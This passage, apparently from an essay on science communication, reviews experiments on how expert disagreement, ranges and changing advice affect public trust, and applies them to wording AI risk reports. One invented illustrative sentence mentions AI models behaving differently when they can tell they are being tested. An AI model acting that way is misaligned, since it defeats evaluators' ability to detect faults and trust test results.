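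Gustafson and Rice counted results without calculating an average effect, and many of the experiments were small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and put the effect of disagreement at −0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would place the average reader who learned of a disagreement at about the 45th percentile of those who did not. Admitting gaps in knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty, raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. They contrast this small benefit with the effect of technical uncertainty, such as ranges, so giving ranges may help less than the earlier review suggests.

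The best-known experiments on numerical ranges are by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, including a replication whose plan they registered in advance, with 5,633 participants by Gustafson and Rice's count. Expressing uncertainty in words slightly reduced people's trust in the source, while expressing it in numbers did not. For example, a report could say that unemployment is 5% but "could be somewhat higher or lower", or it could give a range of 4.7% to 5.3%, which shows how far off the estimate might be.

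Summaries of this work differ on whether numerical uncertainty makes people less certain. Gustafson and Rice write that only the verbal statements did. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, says in its *Paper Summary* that numerical uncertainty also makes people less confident in the number, "as it should". Both agree that people continued to trust the source. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles herself warns that reporting uncertain estimates as exact may cause resentment if people feel misled.

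The effect of expert disagreement also depends on the topic. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on a national sample of 2,247 Americans. Disagreement had some negative effects for climate change, but not for food labels or dangerous machinery. The other three kinds had no significant effect for any topic.

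### Leaving the choice to the public

Post and Bienzeisler ran their German experiment three times, each time with almost 2,000 people. In the news item about schools, for example, the scientist they call an "epistocrat" claimed that research proved a policy right and said that politicians "must now listen to the science". The honest broker reported the same finding and saw good reasons for the same policy, but called for an open discussion of how to weigh it against other concerns.

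People trusted the scientist more when his advice matched what they already wanted, which is what polarised trust means here. This table shows how much more trust the honest broker earned than the epistocrat:

| Advice | Average gain in trust, on a seven-point scale | Gain among people who opposed the advice, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep domestic flights | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Ban domestic flights | 0.38 | 0.51 |
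| Shoot wolves in residential areas | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Protect wolves | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Open schools | 0.03 (could be chance) | 0.26 |
| Close schools | 0.15 (could be chance) | No clear effect |

This reduced polarisation, according to a rough calculation from the regression results. When the scientist wanted to keep domestic flights, trust in the epistocrat differed by about one point between people fairly strongly for and against restrictions on flying, while trust in the honest broker differed by about 0.3 points. When the scientist wanted a ban, the gap narrowed less, from about 1.3 points with the epistocrat to 1.0 with the honest broker.

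Schools were the hardest case, perhaps because Germans had been arguing about them for a year. People who already wanted schools open trusted the honest broker slightly less than the epistocrat, by 0.21 standard deviations. AI is a newer issue for most voters, so their trust may be easier to change now than after parties have campaigned on it for several elections.

Post and Bienzeisler cite earlier research in which scientists lost no credibility by giving policy advice. They also cite a study of the journal Nature's 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for US president. Donald Trump's supporters who read the endorsement trusted the journal less than those who read about its new design. Endorsing a candidate therefore seems riskier than supporting a policy while admitting what the research leaves out.

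Communication that earns more trust may also have less influence. The experiments did not measure whether readers changed their minds about flights, wolves or schools, so the epistocrat may have been more persuasive. An international study that Post and Bienzeisler cite found that, during the pandemic, openness about the drawbacks of a vaccine raised trust in the authorities but made people less willing to take it.

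### Advice that changes and advice that stays the same

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report come out every year, so readers can compare each edition with the last. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) studied how 262 students at Waseda University in Tokyo reacted to repeated advice from someone who was still learning.

The students played a game of guessing the colour of a hidden pot. A blue pot held three blue balls and two red ones, and a red pot held three red and two blue. In each round, an adviser drew three balls, putting each one back, and recommended a colour to a guesser. The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, so the adviser's evidence accumulated. In some versions, the adviser might be rewarded for steering the guesser towards one colour regardless of the truth.

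Guessers who had no other information should always have followed the advice. An honest adviser who went by the majority of three balls would be right 64.8% of the time in the first round, and a biased one would be right half the time by chance. If the two kinds were equally likely, the advice would be right 57.4% of the time, so following it would be better than ignoring it. Yet when a human adviser might be biased, guessers followed the advice only about 75% of the time.

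In an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, guessers were more likely to reject advice that had just changed, but they also trusted advice less the longer it stayed the same. By the paper's estimates, they doubted a recommendation they had heard five times in a row about as much as one that had just reversed. When they were told that the adviser was certainly unbiased, repetition no longer reduced their trust, but reversals still did. This fits the idea that people take repetition as a sign of bias and reversal as a sign of ignorance. However, each reversal also made guessers about 1.5 percentage points more confident that the adviser was unbiased.

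The advisers deserved some of this doubt. Unbiased human advisers changed their advice an average of 3.7 times in ten rounds, compared with 2.6 for a computer that used all the evidence so far. Almost 90% of the humans' recommendations followed the latest three balls. An annual panel could similarly give too much weight to whichever AI model came out just before its deadline.

The game was far simpler than a report on AI. The experiment had only about 20 guessers in each version, the researchers did not register their plan in advance, and the advisers could name a colour but not explain their choice. By contrast, a panel that raises its estimate of a risk from 2% to 5% can print both figures and describe the evidence for the change. If it keeps an estimate the same, it can list the new evidence it considered and explain why that evidence was not enough to change it. The International AI Safety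 Report gave no such explanation when it changed its label for the likelihood of loss of control, and readers could easily have taken the changes for indecision.

A panel would also benefit from showing that it has no stake in the answer, since repetition no longer reduced trust when guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that expert committees publish their procedure for reaching advice. An AI panel could, for example, publish a fixed rule for when a risk counts as "likely".

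### Wording an AI report

These experiments were about films, economics, vaccines, wolves and coloured balls, so their results may not carry over to AI. Koehler thinks that an unfamiliar subject could make people either rely more on experts' credentials and dismiss a small minority, or react more strongly to any sign of conflict. Still, the findings give some guidance on what to put in place of a bare "experts disagree". An AI report could say, with figures invented here for illustration:

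*Of 40 specialists, 31 put the chance of this accident by 2035 below 5%, six between 5% and 20%, and three above 20%. Most of the 31 expect companies to detect the fault in testing. The three do not, because recent models have behaved differently when they could tell that they were being tested.*

Reporting how many experts hold each view matters most when opinion is lopsided. In Field's survey, about 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A report that quoted one of them beside one dissenter would falsely suggest an even split, and even printing the 77% next to the quotations might not fully correct that impression. Koehler's results suggest that two opposing quotations would do less harm on the likelihood of loss of control, where opinion varies greatly. A panel could also choose quotations in proportion to the number of experts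 who hold each view, an approach that Koehler proposes testing but did not test.

Authors should be careful about using ranges to make disagreement look harmless. The ranges that reduced trust only slightly in van der Bles's experiments described uncertainty about a fact. Gladstone AI's range of 4% to 20% represents a disagreement, though it looks like a margin of error, and readers might react to it as they do to other disagreements once they learn where it came from. Authors should therefore state whether a range shows how unsure each expert is or how far the experts differ.

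Giving reasons has less experimental support. The comments in Koehler's economics experiment contained reasons, and they made readers' impressions less accurate. But each comment gave one person's reason without showing how many others shared it. The example above gives the number of specialists behind each reason, so a reader can tell that three of the 40 hold the second one. This seems better than an isolated quotation, though none of these experiments tested it.

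In an experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, researchers told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who did not, possibly because it made them suspect collusion. People who distrust scientists may respond better to evidence they can check for themselves. In the Waseda game, guessers who could draw their own ball followed wrong advice less often than those who had to rely on the adviser. An AI panel could let readers check its conclusions by publishing the test questions and the models' answers beside them.
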